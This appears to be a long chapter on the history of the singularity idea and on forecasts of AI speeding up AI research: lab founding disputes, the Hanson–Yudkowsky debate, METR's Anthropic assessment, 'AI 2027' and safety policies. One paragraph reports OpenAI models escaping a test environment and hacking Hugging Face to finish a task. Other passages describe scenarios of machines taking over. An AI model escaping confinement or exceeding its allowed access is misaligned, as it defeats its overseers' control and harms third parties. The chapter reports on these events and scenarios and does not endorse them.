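Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and led its work on large language models. He had ties to effective altruism and had known about the debate over the Singularity Institute since at least 2011, when he joined Karnofsky's call with Tallinn. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky later married Amodei's sister Daniela, who also worked there.

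Amodei disliked Microsoft's 2019 deal to invest $1 billion in OpenAI because he thought it made the company too commercial. He and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman, and left when that failed. In 2021 about fifteen of them started Anthropic. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, explains that this quarrel about management escalated because Amodei thought AI might devastate civilisation, and so saw Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear as a danger to everyone.

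Anthropic's early money came largely from people with the same worry. Tallinn led its first funding round of $124 million in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for Open Philanthropy's grants, also took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had pledged to give his wealth to effective altruist causes, led the next round of $580 million a year later. A court later convicted him of fraud. Amazon and Google then invested a combined $6 billion for ordinary commercial reasons.

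According to Hao, spending on AI safety research by groups linked to effective altruism passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. The movement also supplied staff, as members of online safety forums urged one another to take jobs at the leading laboratories, especially those that seemed to need watching. These recruits brought their vocabulary with them, including "takeoff", which Vinge had used on the Extropians list in 1998 and which became a common term in the industry.

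Amodei kept much of the idea but avoided its language. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he complained that discussions of radical AI futures often had too "sci-fi" a tone, which made others take the subject less seriously. He preferred the term "powerful AI" to "AGI", and defined it as a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He used "the Singularity" only for a view he rejected, that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days. He expected experiments, physical limits and human institutions to slow things down, though biologists might still make fifty to a hundred years' progress in five to ten. Max More had similarly predicted a surge instead of a singularity in 1998.

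### Why warnings attracted builders

Metz and colleagues point out the paradox that those who profess the greatest fear of AI often try hardest to build it. Altman made the point more provocatively in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, but the claim about DeepMind is right.

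The warning about superintelligent machines can also encourage people to build them. It claims that machines can become far more intelligent than people and that the first such machine may decide the future. A listener who accepts both claims will conclude that this would be the most important invention in history. If he also believes Vinge's claim that competition makes it inevitable, he will think that staying out of the race only leaves the machine to someone else. The institute added that building one without first solving the safety problem would probably be fatal, but an ambitious engineer can accept the other claims and trust himself to be careful enough.

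Fear of a fast takeoff could become a reason to hurry. In the same 2023 message, Altman wrote that the safest combination was probably for AGI to come soon and takeoff to be slow. The usual reasoning is that waiting lets cheap computers accumulate, and the first AGI could then use them all to improve very suddenly. OpenAI's 2021 research plan mentioned this problem under the name "hardware overhang". Yudkowsky had reasoned similarly in 2000, when he wanted to build AI quickly because he feared nanotechnology. The argument is weaker if companies respond to progress by building more computers, as they have done on an enormous scale.

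Safety research also produced better products. Hao writes that OpenAI's work on scaling laws (which predict how models improve with more data and computing power), code generation and training models with human feedback all began as safety projects. Together, these projects led to the language models that made the company commercially successful. Many people who worried about AI felt that Altman had turned their work against its purpose.

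The founders have defended building a technology they warn about. Suleyman saw no contradiction, because the goal was to keep the benefits and reduce the harm. DeepMind's founders believed that understanding the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Anthropic's founders argue that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful developers among the leaders.

This defence works only if the careful builders keep control of what they build, and they have often lost it. When DeepMind's founders sold the company, they turned down a bigger payout from Facebook because Google accepted two conditions: no military use of DeepMind's technology, and an independent board to oversee its AGI. The board first met in August 2015. By the summer of 2026, according to millicosm, DeepMind had no such board and was selling military technology to the government. OpenAI's board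 tried to remove Altman in November 2023 because it no longer trusted him to build AI that would benefit humanity. Investors and employees forced it to back down within five days.

The defence also made it easy to justify starting another company, even though each new laboratory added a competitor to the race its founders said they feared. Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they did not trust Google with DeepMind's technology, and Amodei's group started Anthropic because it did not trust Altman.

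Hassabis told his Stanford audience that he would have preferred AGI to be developed at a research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, where the best scientists could check each step together, even if it arrived ten years later. Instead, he said, the companies are in a prisoners' dilemma, because anyone who takes longer to make a system safer gives an advantage to those who don't. Vinge had predicted that competitors would favour the less restricted machine, and Hassabis was describing the same pressure from inside one of the companies.

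Other people might still have built similar systems. Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto made the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Neither group needed the singularity community's money or arguments. The founders' belief probably made the attempt to build AGI start sooner, but no one knows how much sooner.

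Yudkowsky came to regret the result, complaining that the founders had absorbed too little of the singularity idea. In 2021 he wrote that nothing else Musk had done could make up for the damage that OpenAI's launch had done to humanity's chances of survival by destroying an early spirit of cooperation. In 2023 he called for a worldwide halt to the training of large AI systems. Thiel also thought the idea had shaped the companies, but he complained that their employees had absorbed too much of it. Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, describes a dinner in November 2023 at which Thiel warned Altman that Yudkowsky had "programmed" half of OpenAI's staff to believe in his ideas.

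### Altman's gentle singularity

In June 2025, eight months after Amodei's essay, Altman published an essay titled *The Gentle Singularity*. He opened it by writing that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. Yudkowsky had used the phrase for Vinge's school because nobody outside such a boundary can see in. Altman seems to have meant only that there was no way back.

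His evidence was that scientists already reported being two or three times more productive with AI, and that AI researchers could use the same tools to build better AI. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and conceded that it was different from a system rewriting its own code without help. He also described two feedback loops outside the laboratory. In one, AI earns money that pays for more data centres. In the other, people build the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, and those robots might then run the mines, trucks and factories that make more.

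Altman wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit", along one smooth exponential curve that looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back. He predicted that people in the 2030s would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He expected AI systems to produce new insights in 2026, which they did, and robots to do useful physical work in 2027.

By Vinge's definition, the singularity had not happened. Altman wrote that humanity was only close to building superintelligence, and he gave a timetable for the next decade, which Vinge had thought would be impossible after the singularity. Altman's essay describes a smooth curve of progress and a slow merging of people and machines, and it owes much more to Kurzweil than to Vinge.

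Fortune (2025) took "event horizon" to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, reported a heated argument about it on social media, and suggested that new research might prove Altman right. The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman's essay tried to persuade readers that things would turn out fine when by default they would not. The criticism is fair. Altman listed solving the alignment problem, that is, getting AI to pursue what people really want, as the first step, but he gave no reason to expect that people would solve it in time, and the singularity will be gentle only if they do.

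Other executives made similar claims. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that summer that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, and by January 2026 Musk too had said that people had entered the singularity (prinz, 2026, *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*).

### Hassabis in the foothills

On 19 May 2026, after more than two hours of product announcements at Google's developer conference, Hassabis told the audience that they were standing in "the foothills of the singularity". When Albergotti (2026) asked him about the line a few hours later for *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, Hassabis said that his team had debated it and that he wanted to be authentic about what he was thinking. To him, "singularity" meant "the era that we're in".

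At Stanford later that week, he defined the singularity more precisely as the period around the arrival of AGI, which he expected in 2030, give or take a year. He thought it would begin "a new human era". He estimated that AGI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster, over a decade instead of a century. He had chosen the word "singularity" because he thought society needed to hear it. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) likewise reports his view that people had only a few years left to prepare.

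Hassabis's definition describes an event as large as Vinge's but differs in nearly every other way. AGI only has to match people, while Vinge's singularity begins when something surpasses them. Hassabis also expected a new human era, rather than the end of the human era that Vinge predicted. When Hassabis stressed how uncertain the future was, and criticised other AI leaders for sounding far too sure about it, he meant that the outcome depended on what people did in the next few years. That is closer to Bostrom's 1998 reply to Vinge than to Vinge's own view. Hassabis also made clear, by saying "foothills", that the main event was still ahead.

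Millicosm doubts that Hassabis believed even this much, since he put resources into quantum chemistry that could have gone to automated coding. That would be a strange choice for someone expecting an intelligence explosion, because coding assistants speed up AI research, but less strange for someone whose singularity is an era of scientific discovery. In the summer of 2026 Hassabis stepped back from running DeepMind to work on medical uses of AI.

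### "In the singularity"

Two months after the conference, Musk and Altman both said the singularity had arrived. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至* (2026) reports that Musk made his statement around 23 July, in response to another user's list of recent events. The list included an AI system's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for 87 years; an OpenAI model's disproof of a geometry conjecture that had stood for 80 years; and Anthropic's use of AI to find large numbers of unknown security flaws in software.

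Musk's claim comes closer than the other leaders' to the first half of Vinge's definition, because it relies on machines doing intellectual work that people had tried and failed to do. But these successes were in particular fields, and Vinge meant minds that surpass people generally. The successes fit the signs he expected before the singularity, such as the automation of higher and higher levels of work, better than they fit the singularity itself.

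On a podcast released on 25 July, Altman said, "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He said he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment over lunch, though not very seriously. He had waited for it all his life and thought it would be hugely positive. ABC News defined the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself, bringing rapid progress that may be hard to control. 新智元 adds that Altman still described progress as gradual and said no single moment had felt like a tipping point. He expected superintelligence to arrive steadily. By Vinge's definition, the singularity would not have arrived if superintelligence was still to come.

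A few days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed testing environment, reached the open Internet and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, because it seemed likely to hold models and data they needed to complete a test. This was closer to what Vinge had worried about. He had argued that confinement would fail, but never explained why a machine would try to get out. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis would predict the escape, since getting out helped the models finish their task.

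## How forecasters turned the idea into models of automated AI research

Company leaders could announce the singularity in 2026 partly because the word has no agreed measure. Forecasters needed one, and they first chose the computing power of the human brain, which Vinge had relied on in 1993 and Kurzweil later included in his curves.

### Brains as a yardstick

Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, which detects edges and movement before it passes signals on. Robot vision programs did roughly the same job by the time he made his estimate. He reckoned that a program to match the retina would have to process a million small patches of the image ten times a second, at about a hundred instructions per patch, or a billion instructions per second. He took the whole brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 100 trillion instructions per second.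 In the late 1990s he expected cheap computers to reach this figure in the 2020s.

In 1988 he had published a figure ten times lower. The correction moved the date by only about five years, because a tenfold increase takes just over three doublings, at one every eighteen months. This made the method look more reliable than it was, since it estimated when the hardware would be available but left open how anyone would get a program worth running on it.

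Deep learning suggested a way to include software in the forecasts. A neural network gets its abilities from training, which takes far more computation than running the network afterwards. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

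Cotra compared the training with several biological processes, which she called anchors. The smallest was a single human life up to adulthood. A brain that performs 10^15 operations per second for a billion seconds, or about thirty-two years, performs 10^24 in total. The largest was evolution, with about 10^41 operations across all the nervous systems that led up to humans. The anchors in between came from the amount of data a brain-sized network might need and from the information in the human genome. She weighted each anchor, then estimated, year by year, how much computation the largest AI project could afford as chips got cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew. In the model, AI becomes possible when a project can afford the computation that training requires. Her median date was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

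The smallest and largest anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, so the forecast depended heavily on the weights, which Cotra had to choose by judgement. Yudkowsky reasonably objected that the computation a brain or evolution uses is very weak evidence of how much a quite different kind of machine would need. But anyone who disagreed with Cotra about chip prices could change that one input and see how far the date moved, which nobody could do with Vinge's thirty-year prediction.

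There were good reasons to distrust dates given without a method. Forecasters get little practice when they have to wait twenty years to find out whether they were right. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. More than a third gave a date fifteen to twenty-five years after the prediction. They found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. But experts' predictions were much like everyone else's, and predictions whose dates had already passed were similar to those whose dates were still to come.

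### A sudden takeoff or a spread-out one

Even a correct date for human-level AI would leave open what happens next. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on their shared blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is a nickname for a very fast takeoff.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly "take over the world". He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

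Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest of any real person. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for building better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones to be effective, and that a large community of builders and users accumulates the small ones slowly. He doubted that a small team of AI minds would do any better.

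Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools, such as the mouse, never improved the brains that used them, whereas an AI that improves its own design uses a better mind to make the next improvement. He used the term "recursivity" for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input, and thought it explained why human brains had come to dominate the planet while Engelbart, even with his tools, had not.

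Hanson listed factors that decide how far the winner of a race gets ahead. The gap grows when success depends on a few crucial design choices, and shrinks when rivals can find out what the leader is doing. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. They disagreed about whether AI would depend on a few deep insights in one project or many small ones spread across an industry.

Events have supported Hanson's view of how advances in AI would spread. Ideas leak quickly between AI companies, and rivals have mostly stayed within months of one another. Yudkowsky was closer to right about how AI would be designed. Hanson had admired Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, but general learning methods have been far more successful.

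They met again in 2011 for a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street. According to a sponsor's notice in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), the firm planned a sequel for October 2026 with four new speakers, including the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the dispute as one about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking an AI gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if *k* is below 1.

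Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because it depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that are released late. If all the neutrons had been released immediately, the same *k* would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. Growth therefore depends on how soon each return arrives as well as how large it is. An AI that can improve itself by rewriting its software gets its returns sooner than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

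Yudkowsky described three cases. In the "fizzle", *k* is below 1 because each further gain takes exponentially more work, and even millions of artificial von Neumanns achieve little more than one would. In the "combustion", which he attributed to Hanson, *k* is slightly above 1 and AI gradually speeds up a whole economy. In the "explosion", *k* is well above 1 and one system gets far ahead of the others. He expected the third, but admitted that nobody understood minds as well as Fermi had understood uranium. He wanted each side to write down its curve so that evidence from history could rule some out.

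### Doublings per doubling

Later forecasters based their models of automated AI research on one from the economics of research, in which ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. They applied it to software efficiency, which is how much AI a given set of chips can run. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers.

The central number is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, which is all the research effort anyone has ever put in. In symbols,

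efficiency ∝ (cumulative research)^*r*

Suppose that AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. For efficiency to double, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But there are now twice as many artificial researchers to do it. Dividing by two gives the time that each doubling takes, as a multiple of the last:

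2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

With a first doubling of twelve months, the series looks like this.

| *r* | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Total for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 | No limit |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | About 41 months |
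| Infinite | The same | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 24 months |

At *r* = 0.5, progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing. At *r* = 1, progress is exponential, with a constant doubling time. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and for *r* = 2 the doubling times add up to 12 / (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months.

The bottom row is Yudkowsky's 1996 series, except that the first doubling takes one year instead of two. He in effect assumed that ideas never get harder to find. In 1998 Hanson objected that people make the easiest improvements first, which amounts to saying that *r* is finite. The argument since then has largely been about whether *r* is above 1.

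Forecasters call the case where *r* is above 1 a "software-only singularity", which returns the word to its mathematical meaning. They don't expect growth to become literally infinite, because software must have some maximum efficiency, and *r* should fall as researchers approach it. The useful question is how many doublings can happen before then.

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing the growth rates of research input and efficiency. If input doubles every twelve months and efficiency every nine, *r* is 12/9, or about 1.3. Chan and colleagues' range of 1.2 to 1.9 lies entirely above 1, where growth is explosive. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the whole series of doublings lasts about nine years at 1.2 and three and a half at 1.9. Estimates for other kinds of software vary more widely. Erdil and his colleagues found an *r* below 1 for the chess program Stockfish.

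### The shortage of computers

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. The number of researchers and the supply of chips grew together in the years used to estimate *r*, so it is hard to tell which of them produced the progress. In a software-only singularity, the number of researchers grows without an increase in the supply of chips.

If labour and computing count equally, research speed depends on the square root of each. Doubling the artificial researchers then multiplies research speed by only 1.41 instead of 2, and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) / 1.41 times as long as the last. For progress to accelerate, *r* now has to be above 2. None of the estimates that Chan and colleagues cite is that high.

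The strictest version allows no substitution. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, has applied it to coding. If people spend half their working time on things other than writing code, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work, even instant coding can at most double their output.

One reply is that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If a new method lets a company train the same model with half the computation, the company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. The capacity for experiments then grows along with the artificial researchers, and the threshold goes back to 1. More capable researchers might also choose better experiments, stop failures early and learn more from small models.

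Adding researchers can make up for a shortage of chips only if small experiments are informative. Some ideas succeed in small models and fail in large ones, and the largest models keep growing. The 2025 paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* used data from four AI companies to estimate how well researchers can substitute for chips. They could do so easily if computing was measured as the total used for research, but hardly at all if it was measured as the number of experiments a company could run at the size of the largest models. Because the same data gave both results, the historical record can't yet settle the question.

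### From Davidson's model to "AI 2027"

Tom Davidson, who later defended the weaker singularity hypothesis with Kirk-Giannini, built the first detailed model of this kind for Open Philanthropy in 2023. He used Cotra's estimate of the computation needed for training and added the feedback that she had mostly left out. In his model, AI automates cognitive tasks a few at a time, starting before it matches people overall, and each automated task speeds up the research that leads to the next. He measured takeoff from the point where AI could readily do 20 per cent of these tasks, weighted by economic value, to the point where it could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years, and he thought superintelligence would probably follow within another year.

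This also answers Walsh's objection that human-level intelligence is no natural tipping point, because Davidson's model doesn't have one. In 2025 Davidson and a colleague estimated that, once AI could do all the research on AI software, there was about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of progress in a single year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten.

"AI 2027", published in April 2025, brought such estimates to a much larger audience as a month-by-month story. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a blog post in 2021 imagining AI up to 2026, and much of it came true. OpenAI hired him a year later. He left in mid-2024 after a dispute and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, with the prize-winning forecaster Eli Lifland among his co-authors.

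The scenario follows an invented company that uses each AI system to build the next. Its systems make research on algorithms 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and 50 times as fast by September 2027, and superintelligence arrives at the end of that year. The story then splits into one ending in which the companies keep racing and the machines eventually kill everyone, and another in which people slow down and keep control. Vinge had complained that a novelist could not see past superhuman machines, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimated the pace of progress leading up to them and continued the story for a few years after they arrived.

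The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to arrive, but their median, the date by which they gave it an even chance of arriving, was later and changed over time. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

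Their model estimated when this milestone would arrive from METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knew how long a task an AI must complete to count as an automated coder, or whether any finite length would be enough, and that people disagreed strongly about whether the trend would steepen. They came to prefer a measure of "uplift", which is how much faster programmers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they tracked how quickly the amount above 1 was doubling.

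### Measuring the speed-up

Until 2026, forecasters building these models had hardly any direct evidence of AI speeding up AI research. Most of the evidence they had came from people's own estimates, and people are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 19 per cent slower. METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly for this reason and partly because the survey had a small sample and coarse questions.

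METR then sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

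The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, 1.9 times as fast. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4.

METR was confident that growth in training computation did not explain the faster pace. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably helped to start it. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

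Readers can't check most of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The public part gives decent evidence that Anthropic's models were improving faster. The claim that AI was the main cause depends on METR's judgement of documents that outsiders have not seen.

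Anthropic's own estimate had been slightly lower. In a document published in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

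Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why a factor of two implies a much larger change in what researchers do. Models improve partly through better methods and partly through more training computation. If each used to supply half of the growth and only the methods speed up, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. Assuming that methods supply somewhat more than half, she estimated that they would have to improve two to three times as fast.

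New methods in turn depend on both labour and experiments. If these count equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Since the easy ideas now run out sooner, the help from AI must also keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra arrived at an uplift of roughly ten, as if each researcher did ten days' work in one. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about twelve. The match is encouraging, but the staff figure has the usual faults of self-reports, and Cotra's depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If researchers can easily make up for a shortage of chips, a smaller uplift would produce the same acceleration.

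Few people had expected so much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz also points out that the evidence for acceleration depends heavily on models Anthropic had not released. Someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

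### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI mostly measured tasks rather than the overall pace of research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. The paper also warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with such task measures, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

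According to November figures, OpenAI's agents could finish 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help by October, twice the share in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the jobs that involved watching over training runs, but failed at three-quarters of those that involved writing complex code for running models. The coding limits the speed of any project that needs both kinds of work.

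Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up. In October it reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but its internal index of model capability had kept rising at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. DeepMind attributed its newest model's unusually good score to more computing power and investment. These findings fit the bottleneck argument and are the best evidence against generalising from Anthropic's experience.

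The evidence was less clear seven weeks later, when The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quoted the lab's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He may have meant something looser than what the October report measured, since the article uses the term for any AI that helps scientists design, train or debug its successors. By that definition, a company can have recursive self-improvement without developing AI any faster than before.

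### The November 2026 update

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, since four-fifths of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7. That was five months ahead of the schedule in "AI 2027". Three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent.

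They focused on when the "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, which they define much like the automated coder. It exists when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
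| Extend the trend in staff reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if a software-only singularity occurs | During 2027 |
| The project's own model, keeping only the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

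All the authors now think this researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because they depend heavily on data from one company, and METR's partly redacted estimate was the largest single influence on the authors. The earliest date comes from a model that had just failed to predict events correctly. The few runs left after discarding those that failed to match may have matched by luck if the model's structure is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had missed but could not reach a strong conclusion. Several of the simple trends, however, leave out any further speed-up from automation, so they could also underestimate the pace of progress.

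Others also shortened their forecasts, for partly different reasons. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, described watching AI advance in fields where a computer can check the answer and asking what that meant for AI research. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but now expects it by 2030.

Ege Erdil, among the best-known forecasters with longer timelines, has argued for years that computing power and experiments limit AI research more than the supply of ideas does. In late November he debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast. Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median estimate for full automation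 is 2040. For 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Both men agreed that the difference between their probabilities was not huge, and that either one warranted a serious plan. In 2008, the sceptical side of this argument had doubted that the scenario deserved even a tiny probability.

### The forecasts against events

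The predictions in "AI 2027" are specific enough to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they raised this to about 75 per cent in July. They were grading their own work, but the result was not especially flattering. It shows that the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, though it was still closer than most forecasts.

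Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider set of forecasts with eighteen months of events. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Anyone who expected the advances they promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

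Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. He had also predicted a score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems. That was more than most forecasters expected, but the best score had reached 94 per cent by September.

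Todd traced some of his errors to two habits. He expected a recent acceleration to fade halfway back to the old trend, but it didn't. He also treated equal gains in benchmark scores as equal progress. When ability grows exponentially, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as long as going from 10 to 20, so a score can stay low for years and then rise quickly. This also explains why 2026 seemed so sudden to many people.

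His verdict holds mainly for benchmarks and company revenue. Most forecasters had expected no large effect on economic output or employment by 2026, and they were right.

Vinge's own forecast is harder to judge. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, says nearly every AI safety discussion he hears in San Francisco centres on the kind of event Vinge described, and he recalls Vinge's dates as 2005 to 2030. Vinge's thirty-year deadline passed in 2023, when the best chatbots still failed at tasks that ordinary office workers manage. The event as Vinge defined it had not happened by late 2026, but the 2005 to 2030 range has four years left.

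Vinge gave no probabilities, so nobody can say how surprised he should have been by any particular year. His range was wide, and a forecaster in 1993 could have chosen it by taking Moravec's dates for brain-equivalent hardware. Still, few predictions from that time look as good. Most of the dates that Armstrong and Sotala collected from earlier decades had already failed, and as late as 2024 the median AI researcher expected to wait another thirty years for the kind of result that OpenAI published less than two years later.

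## Safety rules for AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies measured the speed-up partly because they had promised to act once it became large enough. In 2023 METR proposed that developers publish policies describing dangerous abilities their models might acquire and the precautions they would take if that happened. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* calls these frontier safety policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and METR later counted twelve developers with one.

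Somebody could misuse most of these abilities, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon. AI R&D thresholds instead address the danger that AI could speed up AI research enough to bring all the other dangerous abilities sooner, leaving people less time to prepare for them. The companies kept Good's idea of a feedback loop but mostly left out the word "singularity".

### What each company promised

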